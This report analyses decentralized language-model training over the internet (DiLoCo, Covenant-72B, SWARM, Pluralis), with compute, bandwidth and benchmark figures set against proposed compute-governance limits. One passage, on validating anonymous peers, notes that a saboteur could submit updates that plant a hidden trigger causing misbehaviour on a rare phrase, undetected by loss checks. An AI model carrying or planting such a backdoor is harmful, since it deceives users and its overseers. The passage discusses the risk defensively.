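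Each site trains continuously and reports its progress to a central program, the syncer. When a fragment is due, the syncer collects it from whichever sites are ready, averages the versions and sends out the result. The average gives more weight to sites that have processed more text since their last update. The syncer can proceed with a single site, but it waits briefly for more if there is time. A site that has been offline picks up the current model when it returns.

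The researchers tested this by simulating failures during real training runs. They assumed that each chip failed once a year on average, which means a failure every 26 seconds in a cluster of 1.2 million chips. Ordinary training that could drop broken sections and continue did useful work 58% of the time, compared with 88% for Decoupled DiLoCo with the same chips split into eight groups. The resulting 5-billion-parameter models scored almost the same on tests of text, 69.7 for ordinary training and 69.8 for Decoupled DiLoCo.

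The next experiment combined two generations of Google's own AI chips. The slowest group was 18% behind the fastest, before the researchers added further variation. When the syncer waited for all eight groups, they did useful work 84% of the time. When it took whatever was ready, the groups never stopped, but the model's average score on text fell from 54.4 to 51.4. Waiting briefly for stragglers kept every group busy and raised the score to 55.3. These speed differences are small compared with the gap between an old gaming card and an H100.

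The method can also use spare capacity that comes and goes. In one test, a run with four groups of chips was given 12 more for part of the training, to imitate a cycle of day and night. It finished in 62% of the original time, compared with 80% for ordinary training with the same extra chips.

Google DeepMind (2026) reports using the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which it says existing internet links between data centers can provide. A company or government with many sites would therefore not need to lay its own fiber between them, at least for a model of this size. Google's sites are large enough for any registry to list, but the method does not require large sites.

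### What extra replicas cost

How much quality a pool gives up depends on how many replicas it has. Charles and colleagues measured this by training models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight replicas, tuning the settings for each combination. The replicas synchronized every 30 steps. The researchers then trained models of 4 and 10 billion parameters with up to four replicas, using settings predicted from the smaller models. The table shows how DiLoCo's loss (the model's prediction error) differs from that of ordinary data parallelism on the same amount of text. Negative numbers mean DiLoCo did better.

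| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

With a single replica, DiLoCo performs slightly better than ordinary training because the outer optimizer helps even when there are no other replicas to synchronize with. With two replicas, that benefit roughly offsets the loss in performance from splitting the training between them. With eight, the loss is larger than the benefit.

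These percentages look tiny, but loss falls slowly as compute grows. Charles and colleagues fitted a formula to their results, in which L is the loss, N the number of parameters and M the number of replicas:

L ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

Doubling the number of replicas raises the loss by about 0.8%. Doubling the compute, with the model and its training text growing together, lowers it by a little over 3%. The 1.1% penalty for eight replicas at 2.4 billion parameters therefore cancels about a third of a doubling, and the pool would need roughly 25% more compute to make up for it. Its effective compute, the amount of centralized training that would give an equally good model, is about 80% of what it uses. Epoch AI compares eight replicas with one and estimates a larger penalty, a factor of 1.5 in compute. The formula gives about 1.6 for the same comparison.

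It was therefore plausible that a government could split a training run across 20 data centers by using 30% more compute, as in Scher and Thiergart's example, though the measurements only go up to eight.

The formula gives the same percentage penalty for models of every size, although the measured penalty shrank as models grew. Charles and colleagues also fitted a separate curve for each number of replicas. Those curves imply that DiLoCo with four replicas should match ordinary training at a few billion parameters, but the gap was about 0.3% at both 2.4 billion and 10 billion. Less careful tuning of the largest models may explain this, but it is a reason to doubt that the penalty disappears with scale.

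Synchronizing every 30 steps is also much more frequent than INTELLECT-1's interval of 100 steps or the 500 used in the original experiments. Charles and colleagues tried intervals of up to 300 steps on some models and found that loss rose with the interval, though less for larger models.

The main evidence on larger numbers of replicas is still from 2023. Douillard, Feng and colleagues trained their 150-million-parameter model with up to 64 replicas. Each replica took the same number of steps, so adding replicas added compute and text. Going from one replica to eight lowered perplexity from 16.23 to 15.02. Going from eight to 64 used eight times as much compute and lowered it only to 14.96. A model that small may have had little left to gain from more text, so larger models could make better use of the extra replicas.

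## Covenant-72B: training with anonymous, paid participants

INTELLECT-1 never had more than 14 nodes, and its organizers approved everyone who supplied one. Covenant AI, a company that develops pooled training on a cryptocurrency network, later ran a larger pool that anyone with the right hardware could join without asking permission or giving a name. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting language model, which has 72.7 billion parameters. Participants trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens in return for cryptocurrency.

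The run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming six operations per parameter per token. That is eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring for a run of this size and prohibit one slightly more than twice as large.

### What each participant had to bring

Each participant, which Lidin and colleagues call a peer, held one replica of the model. At least 70 peers contributed at some point, but the software never combined the work of more than 20 at once, and the average was 16.9. Lidin and colleagues consider 70 a minimum because they counted registrations, which can change hands. But one owner could have held several registrations, so the number of people may have been smaller. The run lasted 6,190 rounds of about 21 minutes each, or roughly three months.

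Every peer needed at least eight B200s, which are Nvidia data center chips newer than the H100, not consumer hardware. At 16 bytes per parameter, a replica needs nearly 1,200 gigabytes of memory, which eight B200s can provide but which would take 49 RTX 4090 gaming cards. Servers with eight B200s draw up to about 14 kilowatts each and normally stand in data centers, whether their users own or rent them. Fair Observer's opinion article *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) is therefore probably wrong to describe the run as happening "entirely outside a corporate data center".

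A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so the minimum equipment for one peer is equivalent to about 18 H100s, just over the limit of 16 in MIRI's draft. A registry with that limit would have covered every peer in this run. The American threshold of 2023 was thousands of times too high to cover any of them.

### Sending only the largest changes

The run used SparseLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo introduced by Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*. At the end of each round, a replica sends only the largest changes to its parameters, each rounded to one of four values. It keeps everything else and adds most of it to its next update, a technique called error feedback.

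If Δ is the replica's new update and e is what it kept from earlier rounds, each exchange works like this:

v = 0.95 × e + Δ

sent = the largest entries of v, rounded

new e = v − sent

The table shows two rounds for a model with five parameters. In each round, the replica sends the two entries with the largest absolute values. The example leaves out the rounding.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
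|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: new update | 0.50 | −0.08 | 0.04 | −0.30 | 0.06 |
| Sent | 0.50 | | | −0.30 | |
| Kept | 0 | −0.08 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Round 2: new update | 0.10 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.07 |
| New update plus 95% of what it kept | 0.10 | −0.196 | 0.058 | −0.05 | 0.127 |
| Sent | | −0.196 | | | 0.127 |
| Kept | 0.10 | 0 | 0.058 | −0.05 | 0 |

The fifth parameter moved only slightly in each round, but in the same direction both times, so by the second round its accumulated change was large enough to send. Without error feedback, the replica would have sent the first parameter's 0.10 instead, and the other replicas would never have received the fifth parameter's change. Rounding errors also go into the remainder, so if rounding had turned 0.50 into 0.48, the replica would have kept the missing 0.02.

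In Covenant-72B, the software divided the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent 64 values from each, or 1.6%. Each value took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position in the block. Uncompressed, every parameter would have taken 32 bits:

compression = (4,096 × 32) / (64 × (2 + 12)) ≈ 146

A full update therefore shrank from 291 gigabytes to about 2. That is about 37 times smaller than with INTELLECT-1's earlier method, which cut each number to 8 bits.

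Sarfi and colleagues tested the method on a model with 512 million parameters and eight replicas. Ordinary training exchanged gradients at every step, and the other methods exchanged updates every 15 steps:

| Method | Size of one update | Number of exchanges | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1,020 megabytes | 2,445 | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 512 megabytes | 163 | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 3.1% of values | 17 megabytes | 163 | 2.70 |
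| SparseLoCo, sending 0.8% of values | 5 megabytes | 163 | 2.79 |

Surprisingly, sending only 3% of a replica's update can produce a better model than sending all of it. Sarfi and colleagues think error feedback serves the same purpose as the momentum in DiLoCo's outer optimizer, because both keep a decaying sum of past updates. Removing momentum from DiLoCo raised the loss from 2.76 to 2.87. SparseLoCo uses error feedback without separate outer momentum, and using both made the model much worse.

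The largest test model had 2 billion parameters, and Covenant-72B is 36 times larger. Nobody trained a centralized copy of it on the same text, so the quality lost to compression at this scale is unknown. Late in the run, the loss improved less than expected, so the organizers applied only 65% of each combined update, which helped.

### How much time went into computing

In each round, peers had a fixed 20 minutes to train for 30 steps. They then uploaded their updates to storage rented from Cloudflare and downloaded one another's. Lidin and colleagues report that this exchange took 70 seconds on average, with each peer limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Computing would then take 94.5% of the time, compared with about 82% in INTELLECT-1, which synchronized a much smaller model less often.

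These figures seem inconsistent. A compressed update of 2 gigabytes takes about 145 seconds to upload at 110 megabits per second. With 20 contributors, each peer also has to download 19 updates, which takes about 10 minutes at 500 megabits per second. At those speeds, peers would spend only about 62% of their time computing. To finish in the reported 70 seconds, they would need to download at more than 4 gigabits per second. The reported time would be roughly right if the limits applied to each of a server's eight chips, but then the run needed much faster connections than the stated limits suggest.

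Each peer's downloads also grow with the pool, because it fetches every other contributor's update. In a ring like INTELLECT-1's, the amount each node receives hardly changes as more nodes join. For a model of this size, SparseLoCo would lose its download advantage over an 8-bit ring at about 70 contributors, unless a central server combined the updates first.

The 94.5% figure counts the whole 20-minute window as computing, whether or not the chips were busy. Each peer processed about 12 million tokens in the 30 steps. Eight B200s running at 40% of their rated speed, which is typical, would take about 12 minutes to do that. Either the chips ran less efficiently than usual or peers spent part of the window waiting.

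The same batch sizes and times imply that the whole pool averaged about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. In December 2025, while the run was under way, Epoch AI put the network's speed at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, more than ten times as high. The lower figure follows from the run's own records and is probably more accurate.

### Checking strangers' work

When anyone can join a pool, some updates are likely to be bad. A peer might run faulty software, copy another peer's update to get paid without doing any work, or deliberately try to damage the model. BOINC's solution, repeating jobs on a second computer, would be very expensive for three months of training on B200s.

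Covenant AI instead checks whether an update improves the model. Its scoring system is called Gauntlet, and Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, explain how it works. A validator, a computer that judges the peers, carries out several checks:

1. It confirms that the update arrived on time and in the right format, and compares a few of the peer's parameters with its own to see whether the peer is training the current model.
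2. It applies the update to a copy of the model and measures the loss on a random sample of text before and after. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the update scores 0.002.
3. It repeats the measurement on text that it had assigned to that peer alone. An honest update should help more with this text than with random text, because the peer has just trained on it. A copied update should not.
4. It converts the scores into a long-term ranking, using a rating system designed for multiplayer games. Scores vary too much from round to round for the validator to rely on a single one.

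The highest-ranked peers contribute to the next version of the model. The validator can measure the loss for only some of the peers in each round. In an earlier run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, it combined updates from 15 peers at a time but tested only five per round, so it accepted most updates based on the peers' past records.

A peer could build up a good record and then send one destructive update. To limit the damage, the software scales each update according to the typical size of the others, so no peer can outweigh the rest by sending very large numbers. With 17 contributors, one bad update makes up about 6% of the average.

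Subtler sabotage is harder to stop. A peer could send updates that lower the loss on ordinary text but also teach the model to misbehave when a rare phrase appears. Tests on random text would probably miss this. Lidin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that Gauntlet may not catch some malicious behavior. Its checks provide good evidence that an update was useful on average, but they cannot prove that it was harmless, and they do not identify who sent it.

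Openness also meant that some of the pool's computing power did not contribute to the model. An average of 24.4 peers submitted updates each round, but the software used updates from only 16.9 of them. It rejected some because they failed the checks or ranked too low, and the organizers kept spare peers ready to replace any that left. If the unused peers did a full share of work, the pool used about 44% more compute than went into the model.

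### Paying in tokens

Peers received their pay through Bittensor, a blockchain network whose currency is TAO. Bittensor consists of subnets, each devoted to one kind of AI work, and Covenant AI's subnet for training models was called Templar. According to CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO*, a subnet can have up to 64 validators and 192 workers. The validators post their scores publicly on the blockchain, and the network combines the scores and pays out newly created tokens. Validators must deposit their own tokens, which they can lose if they cheat.

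In the 2025 version of Gauntlet, a peer's pay was proportional to the square of the difference between its score and the lowest score in the group. A peer three points above the lowest would earn nine times as much as a peer one point above it. Lidin and colleagues chose this rule to encourage someone with ten chips to combine them into one strong peer instead of registering ten weak ones. The rule also puts owners of small machines at a disadvantage, so a pool of this kind would tend to attract professional operators even if the model were small enough for home hardware.

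The tokens had to be worth enough to cover the cost of the servers, and their value depended on investors. Bittensor halved its daily output of new tokens in December 2025, from 7,200 to 3,600 TAO for the whole network. BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf* adds that a subnet now receives new tokens only if investors put more money into it than they take out. The organizers had planned to reduce the size of the training steps on a fixed schedule. At one point they had fewer peers than expected and needed more steps to get through the text, so they held the step size constant for a while and extended the run.

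The network was also less decentralized than its payment system might suggest. Covenant AI wrote the software and chose the model, the training text and the schedule. In the 2025 version, the validator with the largest deposit decided which peers contributed. All updates passed through one company's storage. According to CVJ.CH, a single foundation controls Bittensor's blockchain.

### About as good as a model from 2023

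Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models trained on centralized clusters: Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in July 2023, and K2, an open model from the LLM360 project. The scores are the percentages of questions the models answered correctly without worked examples in the prompt.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
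| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B roughly matched Llama-2-70B with a little under 60% of the training compute. Covenant AI had access to better training text than Meta did in 2023, so the result does not mean that pooled training is more efficient. The final phase of the run, little more than 1% of the training, shows how much the text matters. Peers trained on about 14 billion tokens of higher-quality material, including instructions, code and mathematics, and the model's MMLU score rose from 62.5 to 67.1. Before that phase, the model was behind Llama-2-70B on MMLU.

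Covenant AI then trained the model further for conversation on its own, outside the pool. The chat model solved 63.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 52.2% for the chat version of Llama-2-70B and 79.0% for K2's.

Llama 2 was not a leading model even when it was new. OpenAI had reported a score of 86.4% on MMLU for GPT-4 in March 2023. Covenant-72B appeared three years later, and its chat version scored 67.4% with the same number of worked examples. Leading models passed 90% in 2024, and by 2026 the test was too easy to distinguish between them. The pool was therefore more than three years behind the leading companies in capability. It also used about a thousandth as much compute as Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, judging by Epoch AI's estimate.

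### Psyche and Consilience

Nous Research, another start-up, built a rival network called Psyche and used it to train Consilience, a model with 40 billion parameters. Unlike Covenant AI, it approved participants in advance. Its training method, DeMo, also sends only the most important part of each update, but after every step instead of every 30. The version that Lidin and colleagues tested had processed 1.2 trillion tokens, which works out at about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, 60% of Covenant-72B's total. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing, and 63.7% on HellaSwag, below INTELLECT-1's 70.3% despite using nearly five times the compute. The comparison is less damning than it looks, because the run was unfinished, models often improve sharply in the last phase of training, and the testers were competitors of Nous Research. Still, Consilience shows that a large pool can use a great deal of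 compute without producing a good model.

### The networks and the record since

Covenant AI left Bittensor after publishing its paper. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused the network of "decentralization theater" and said that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves held far more control than the public believed. According to BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*, Covenant AI alleged that its subnets had lost their token payments and that visible token sales had put it under financial pressure during the dispute. Nobody had independently confirmed these allegations when the article appeared. TAO fell by about 18%. Steeves had worked closely with Covenant AI's researchers and co-wrote the 2025 paper on Gauntlet with them. Whether or not the allegations are true, the payment system that the largest pool depended on broke down within months of the pool's success, over a dispute about who controlled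 it.

Lidin and colleagues described Psyche's Consilience run as still going in March 2026, and Nous does not seem to have released a finished model since.

0G Labs (2026) disputes Covenant-72B's record, saying that it trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025 with the Chinese telephone company China Mobile. The claim rests on *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which showed that its software could train a model of that size on clusters of data center chips over connections of 1 gigabit per second. But the number of parameters is a poor measure of how much training a model has received, and a short test of a huge model can take far less compute than a full run of a smaller one. In March 2026, 0G Labs announced that it had begun training the model again in public and would release all the results, which would allow outsiders to check the claim.

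Covenant-72B seems to be the largest pretraining run over the internet, measured by compute, reported by December 2026. The most recent such run, which *Pluralis* participants completed in June, used 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP according to *Agora* (2026), about a sixteenth of Covenant-72B's total.

Centralized projects with modest resources have meanwhile started larger training runs. Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University, started training a model with 535 billion parameters in August 2026. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori donated the computing time, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the planned total at about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, on 11 racks of 72 chips each. That is more than five times the total for Covenant-72B,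 which Covenant AI trained with computing power from at least 70 paid peers.

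## Home graphics cards: SWARM and Pluralis's volunteer network

Each replica in INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B needed a server with eight data center chips. Very few households own one, but millions own a gaming computer with a fast graphics card, and Buterin's soft pause would not restrict those computers. Gaming computers can help train a large model only if the pool splits the model among them. They then have to exchange data many times in every training step, so low-communication methods like DiLoCo are not enough.

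### What fits on one card

The 16 bytes of memory that training usually needs per parameter hold five separate numbers. Most of the arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers, which are faster. But a single update is often too small to change a 16-bit number at all, so the software also keeps a 32-bit copy of the parameters and applies the updates to that. The optimizer, usually a method called Adam, keeps two running averages per parameter. For a model with 10 billion parameters, this adds up as follows:

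| What the software stores | Bytes per parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, 16-bit | 2 | 20 gigabytes |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 20 gigabytes |
| Parameters, 32-bit copy | 4 | 40 gigabytes |
| Running average of the gradients | 4 | 40 gigabytes |
| Running average of the squared gradients | 4 | 40 gigabytes |
| All five | 16 | 160 gigabytes |

Even the RTX 5090, the successor to the RTX 4090, has only 32 gigabytes of memory. The software can move the last three items to the computer's main memory and have the CPU apply the updates. The card would still have to hold 40 gigabytes, which is too much even without the intermediate results.

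A single layer is much smaller. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) points out that one layer of Meta's Llama 3 70B takes up about 2 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. With gradients and the optimizer's records, it would need about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a 24-gigabyte card. So a pool of home cards could in principle hold a very large model, if it had enough cards and they could pass their results along quickly enough.

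### SWARM's replaceable machines

Pipeline parallelism normally uses a fixed chain of machines, so one slow or missing machine holds up the rest. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) replaced the chain with a series of groups, called stages. Every machine in a stage holds the same layers, so any of them can do that stage's work. Several of the researchers had worked on the Bengali model of 2021.

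A program called a trainer, which needs no graphics card, sends each small batch of text to a machine in the first stage. That machine passes its results to one in the second stage, and so on. The trainer sends more batches to faster machines, so one that takes half as long as another receives twice as many. If a machine fails to respond, the trainer bans it temporarily and sends the batch to another in the same stage. Gradients travel back through the stages, and once a stage has accumulated enough of them, its machines average them and update their parameters.

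A stage that loses too many machines will still slow down the others. To prevent this, the machines compare queue lengths every five minutes, and one from the least busy stage moves to the busiest, downloading that stage's parameters from the machines already there. Ryabinin and colleagues simulated this using 32 hours of recorded arrivals and departures. Rebalancing raised the pool's average throughput from 83% to 96% of the best possible, and its throughput in the last hour from 45% to 89%.

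### The square-cube law

Larger models make better use of slow connections in a pipeline. Inside a model, a list of numbers represents each token, and the length of this list is the model's width. A machine sends one such list per token to the next stage, so traffic grows in proportion to the width. Computing grows with the square of the width, because a layer of width d has roughly 12 × d² parameters. Each parameter takes two operations per token on the way forward, which gives:

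operations per number sent = (2 × 12 × d²) / d = 24 × d

Ryabinin and colleagues call this the square-cube law, because the work of multiplying two square grids of numbers grows with the cube of their side, while the amount of data to send grows only with the square. They tested it on 12 servers, each running one layer on one data center chip, over connections of 500 megabits per second. The table compares two of their models. The wider one matches the width of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020.

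| | Width 4,096 | Width 12,288 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers sent per token | 4,096 | 12,288 | 3 |
| Operations per token in one layer | 0.4 billion | 3.6 billion | 9 |
| Operations per number sent | about 98,000 | about 295,000 | 3 |
| Measured share of time spent computing | 32% | 82% | 2.6 |
| The same with a 100-millisecond round trip | 15% | 60% | 4 |

At a delay of 100 milliseconds, which is typical between continents, both models lost a good deal of computing time, but the wide model still spent more than half its time computing.

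A faster card finishes its layers sooner and needs a faster connection to stay busy, so better hardware in the pool offsets some of the benefit of a wider model under this law.

### SWARM's four-week run

For their largest experiment, Ryabinin and colleagues rented 400 T4s, low-power data center chips, from a cloud provider that could take them back at any moment. The model had 48 layers, but each block of 16 shared one set of parameters, so it had only 1 billion parameters while needing as much computing as an ordinary model with 13 billion. They trained it for about four weeks, and it learned about as much per step as a copy trained in the ordinary way on 128 A100s, Nvidia's leading data center chip before the H100.

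They also measured how many text samples the pool could process per second and compared this with an estimate for a perfect network:

| Hardware | Shared parameters | Separate parameters for each layer |
|---|---|---|
| 400 T4s | 17.6 of a possible 19.2 | 8.8 of a possible 19.3 |
| 56 A100s | 16.9 of a possible 25.5 | 8.0 of a possible 25.1 |
| Both together | 27.3 | 13.4 |

Sharing parameters made a large difference. With separate parameters, which nearly all large language models use, the T4s reached 46% of their potential speed and the A100s 32%. A pool combining both kinds of chip was much faster than either kind alone.

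Even with shared parameters and 8-bit compression, keeping a T4 busy took about 320 megabits per second of upload and 400 of download, plus roughly another 100 in total for averaging and other traffic. Epoch AI puts typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second, and an RTX 4090 is more than twice as fast as a T4. SWARM could handle machines joining and leaving, but it needed faster connections than most homes have.

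### Sending 40 numbers instead of 4,096

Pluralis Research, a start-up that wants communities to train and own large models together, built on SWARM and set out to shrink the traffic between stages. Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* gives the example of a model of width 4,096, in which the results for a text of 4,096 tokens take up 67 megabytes. Sending them at 100 megabits per second takes about 5 seconds. An RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, needs 0.04 to 0.07 seconds to process its layer, so it would spend about 99% of its time waiting. Cutting the traffic by a factor of 100 would reduce the sending time to about 0.05 seconds, roughly the same as the computing time.

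Compressing these results is harder than compressing the updates that replicas exchange in DiLoCo, because an error at one stage enters the next layer's calculation and can grow as it passes through the model. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) reports that training failed to converge when standard methods, such as sending only the largest values, were used at around this rate of compression.

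Their own method, which Pluralis first called Protocol Models, relies on the fact that each layer of a language model adds something to a token's list of numbers and passes the sum on. Ramasinghe and colleagues noticed that, during ordinary training, the tables of numbers that produce these additions come to use mostly a small set of directions. They then required every layer to build its additions from the same k directions, so a machine only has to send k numbers per token, one for each direction.

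If X is the token's current list, F its starting list and U the table of shared directions, the machines calculate:

sent = (X − F) × U

received X = sent × Uᵀ + F

For example, suppose the width is 4 and there is one shared direction, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A token starts as (1, 0, 2, −1), and the layers so far have added three times the shared direction, giving (2.5, 1.5, 3.5, 0.5). The sender subtracts the starting list and sends the number 3. The receiver already has the starting list and the direction, so it can rebuild all four numbers exactly. The corrections traveling back through the model can be compressed the same way.

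Most of the experiments used a width of 4,096 and a k of 40, hence the claimed hundredfold reduction. Ramasinghe and colleagues call the method lossless. The transmission is lossless, but the rule also limits what each layer can do, so they had to check whether the model still learned as well.

In their tests, a 640-million-parameter model trained with the compression on 12 billion tokens reached a perplexity of 12.53 on a standard collection of web text, slightly better than the 12.61 of an ordinary model. On simulated connections of 80 megabits per second, a 2-billion-parameter model processed 592 tokens per second with the compression and 36 without it, compared with 603 on data center links.

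They then trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama on 64 L4s, small data center chips, in four cloud regions on three continents. The connections ranged from 60 to 350 megabits per second, and the pool trained as fast as one in a single region. Without compression, it was 13 times slower. The test ran over the real internet but didn't use home computers. It is good evidence about speed but weaker evidence about the quality of a fully trained model of this size.

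This paper and the SWARM paper both passed peer review at academic conferences. The evidence on Pluralis's public runs comes only from the company.

### Opening the pool to the public

Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists three public runs. The compute figures for the first and last are calculated at six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Date | Tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
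| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 36.6 billion | about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Pluralis-8B | May and June 2026 | about 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 62.4 billion | about 4.9 × 10^21 FLOP |

(Pluralis's website gives 531.8 billion tokens for the second run. The batch size and number of steps in *Agora*, the company's paper about it, work out at 503 billion.)

Node0-7.5B drew more than 1,700 consumer cards from around the world, according to Snewin, but it stopped long before the model was fully trained. Many of the rounds in which machines averaged their gradients failed or finished only partly, and some machines averaged with just 10% of their peers. The software let them continue anyway, so copies of the same layers drifted apart. Slow newcomers also held up the run, because SWARM's original rule gave new machines work first to measure their speed. Snewin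 moved them to the back of the queue.

For Pluralis-8B, the company switched from averaging gradients to averaging parameters. Each machine updates its own parameters, and every 20 steps the machines in a stage average a different 5% of them, covering the full set every 400 steps. Training continues during the exchange. The run did nearly 20 times as much computing as Node0-7.5B with far fewer machines (330 from contributors, plus Pluralis's own).

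The run lasted 40 days and coped well with turnover. *Agora* records 669 arrivals and 607 departures. At about step 40,000, many contributors left at once, and the model's loss rose but recovered within a few thousand steps.

### How much of Pluralis-8B ran at home

Pluralis set out to show that training doesn't depend on data centers. It accepted only consumer and workstation cards and one similar data center model, the L40S. Over the whole run, 55% of contributors' machines used gaming cards, either the RTX 4090 or 5090. That share fell to about 40% by the end, when the L40S was the most common model.

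Many of the gaming cards were probably not in homes either. The median contributor's machine had 504 gigabytes of main memory, and the minimum for joining was 80, while gaming computers usually have 16 to 64. The company says its runs combine home cards with machines rented from cloud providers and GPU marketplaces, and these figures suggest that a large part of the pool was rented.

Pluralis also supplied much of the computing. It divided the model into seven stages and ran the first and last entirely on its own cloud machines. Contributors could join only the middle five, where Pluralis also kept four of its own machines per stage. Only the company's machines combined the parameters during averaging, because a contributor who left halfway through could have spoiled the result for everyone in the stage.

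*Agora* reports the rated speed of each stage, which works out to about 504 trillion FLOP/s, or half an H100, for each of Pluralis's 24 machines in the first and last stages. If its 20 machines in the middle stages had the same rating, the company provided about 56% of the pool's rated speed during the most productive part of the run. Early on, Pluralis put its own share at 92%.

A pause that switched off cloud data centers would therefore have stopped this run, whatever it allowed people to do at home. MIRI's draft treaty might also have covered the run, because those 44 machines would add up to about 22 H100-equivalents, above the draft's limit of 16. Each contributor's machine would have been far below the limit.

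This dependence on the company may be temporary, since machines in Pluralis-13B passed results directly to one another instead of through central trainers. *Agora* says no single party ever holds the whole model, but Pluralis's own machines covered every stage of the 8-billion-parameter run, so the company could have assembled it.

### What the pool achieved

The pool had about the same rated speed as 40 H100s. It processed 4.2 tokens per trillion operations of rated capacity, 63% of what an H100 cluster achieves on a similar model, so just over 100 machines at a time did the work of about 25 H100s. The machines in the middle stages, most of which belonged to contributors, used about 20% of their rated speed for training, roughly half of what is typical in a data center. The low usage was partly deliberate, because Pluralis kept spare capacity there in case contributors left.

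The company reports the model's final loss, 2.41, rather than test scores. It compared the model with a centralized run on the same data, which had a slightly lower loss but covered only the first 27,000 of 60,000 steps. Both models used the same compressed design, so the comparison measures the effect of unreliable machines but not any harm from the compression. Pluralis had set the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, to shrink over 154,900 steps, but the run ended with the rate still above 60% of its peak. Models often improve noticeably as the rate falls, so Pluralis-8B was probably worse than it could have been.

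Pluralis limited the pool to about 60 contributors at a time, and only 208 of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join ever got in. Adding machines to a stage makes averaging less reliable and gives their parameters more chances to drift apart, so Pluralis chose not to add its own machines to the last stage, even though that stage was slowing the others down. The alternative is to split the model into more stages, but then each batch has to cross the internet more times.

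*Agora* argues that larger models will be easier to train this way because of the square-cube law. That is plausible for the traffic between stages, but larger models also need more machines, and nobody has yet tested this method with thousands of them at once. The 612 addresses are also few compared with the number of gaming cards that exist.

### How many cards exist and what they are worth

The next table compares two gaming cards with an H100. Speeds are for dense 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia sometimes advertises figures twice as high, but these apply only when half the numbers are zero in a particular pattern. The gaming cards are listed at their launch prices, though buyers have often paid more.

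| | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 165 | 210 | 989 |
| Memory | 24 gigabytes | 32 gigabytes | 80 gigabytes |
| Maximum power | 450 watts | 575 watts | 700 watts |
| Price | $1,600 | $2,000 | about $31,000 |
| Price per trillion FLOP/s | about $10 | about $10 | about $31 |
| Billion FLOP/s per watt | 367 | 365 | 1,413 |

For the same speed, gaming cards cost about a third as much as an H100 but use nearly four times as much electricity. They are good value for someone who already owns one, but the electricity bill makes them less so for anyone who has to run one around the clock.

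Nobody publishes a count of the cards households own, but two sources allow a rough estimate. The first is the monthly hardware survey on Steam, the largest online store for computer games. Around 2% of the computers in recent surveys had a card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, the minimum for Pluralis-8B. Steam had 132 million monthly users in 2021, the last time its owner, Valve, gave a clear figure. If 2% of them had such a card, that would be about 2.6 million cards. Steam probably has more users now, but the survey is voluntary and may not be representative.

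Estimating from shipments gives a higher figure. Manufacturers have shipped roughly 30 to 50 million desktop graphics cards a year since 2021, or about 200 million by the end of 2025. If 3% of those had at least 24 gigabytes of memory, that would be 6 million cards. The 3% is a guess, and some of the cards went to cryptocurrency miners or AI companies, or no longer work.

A reasonable range is therefore 2.5 to 6 million cards. Many are older than the RTX 4090, so if we assume the average card is a seventh as fast as an H100, together they are worth about 350,000 to 850,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips at 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, so the cards would add 2 to 5% to that. They would match one to three of the largest data centers of the time, which held about 300,000 H100-equivalents each.

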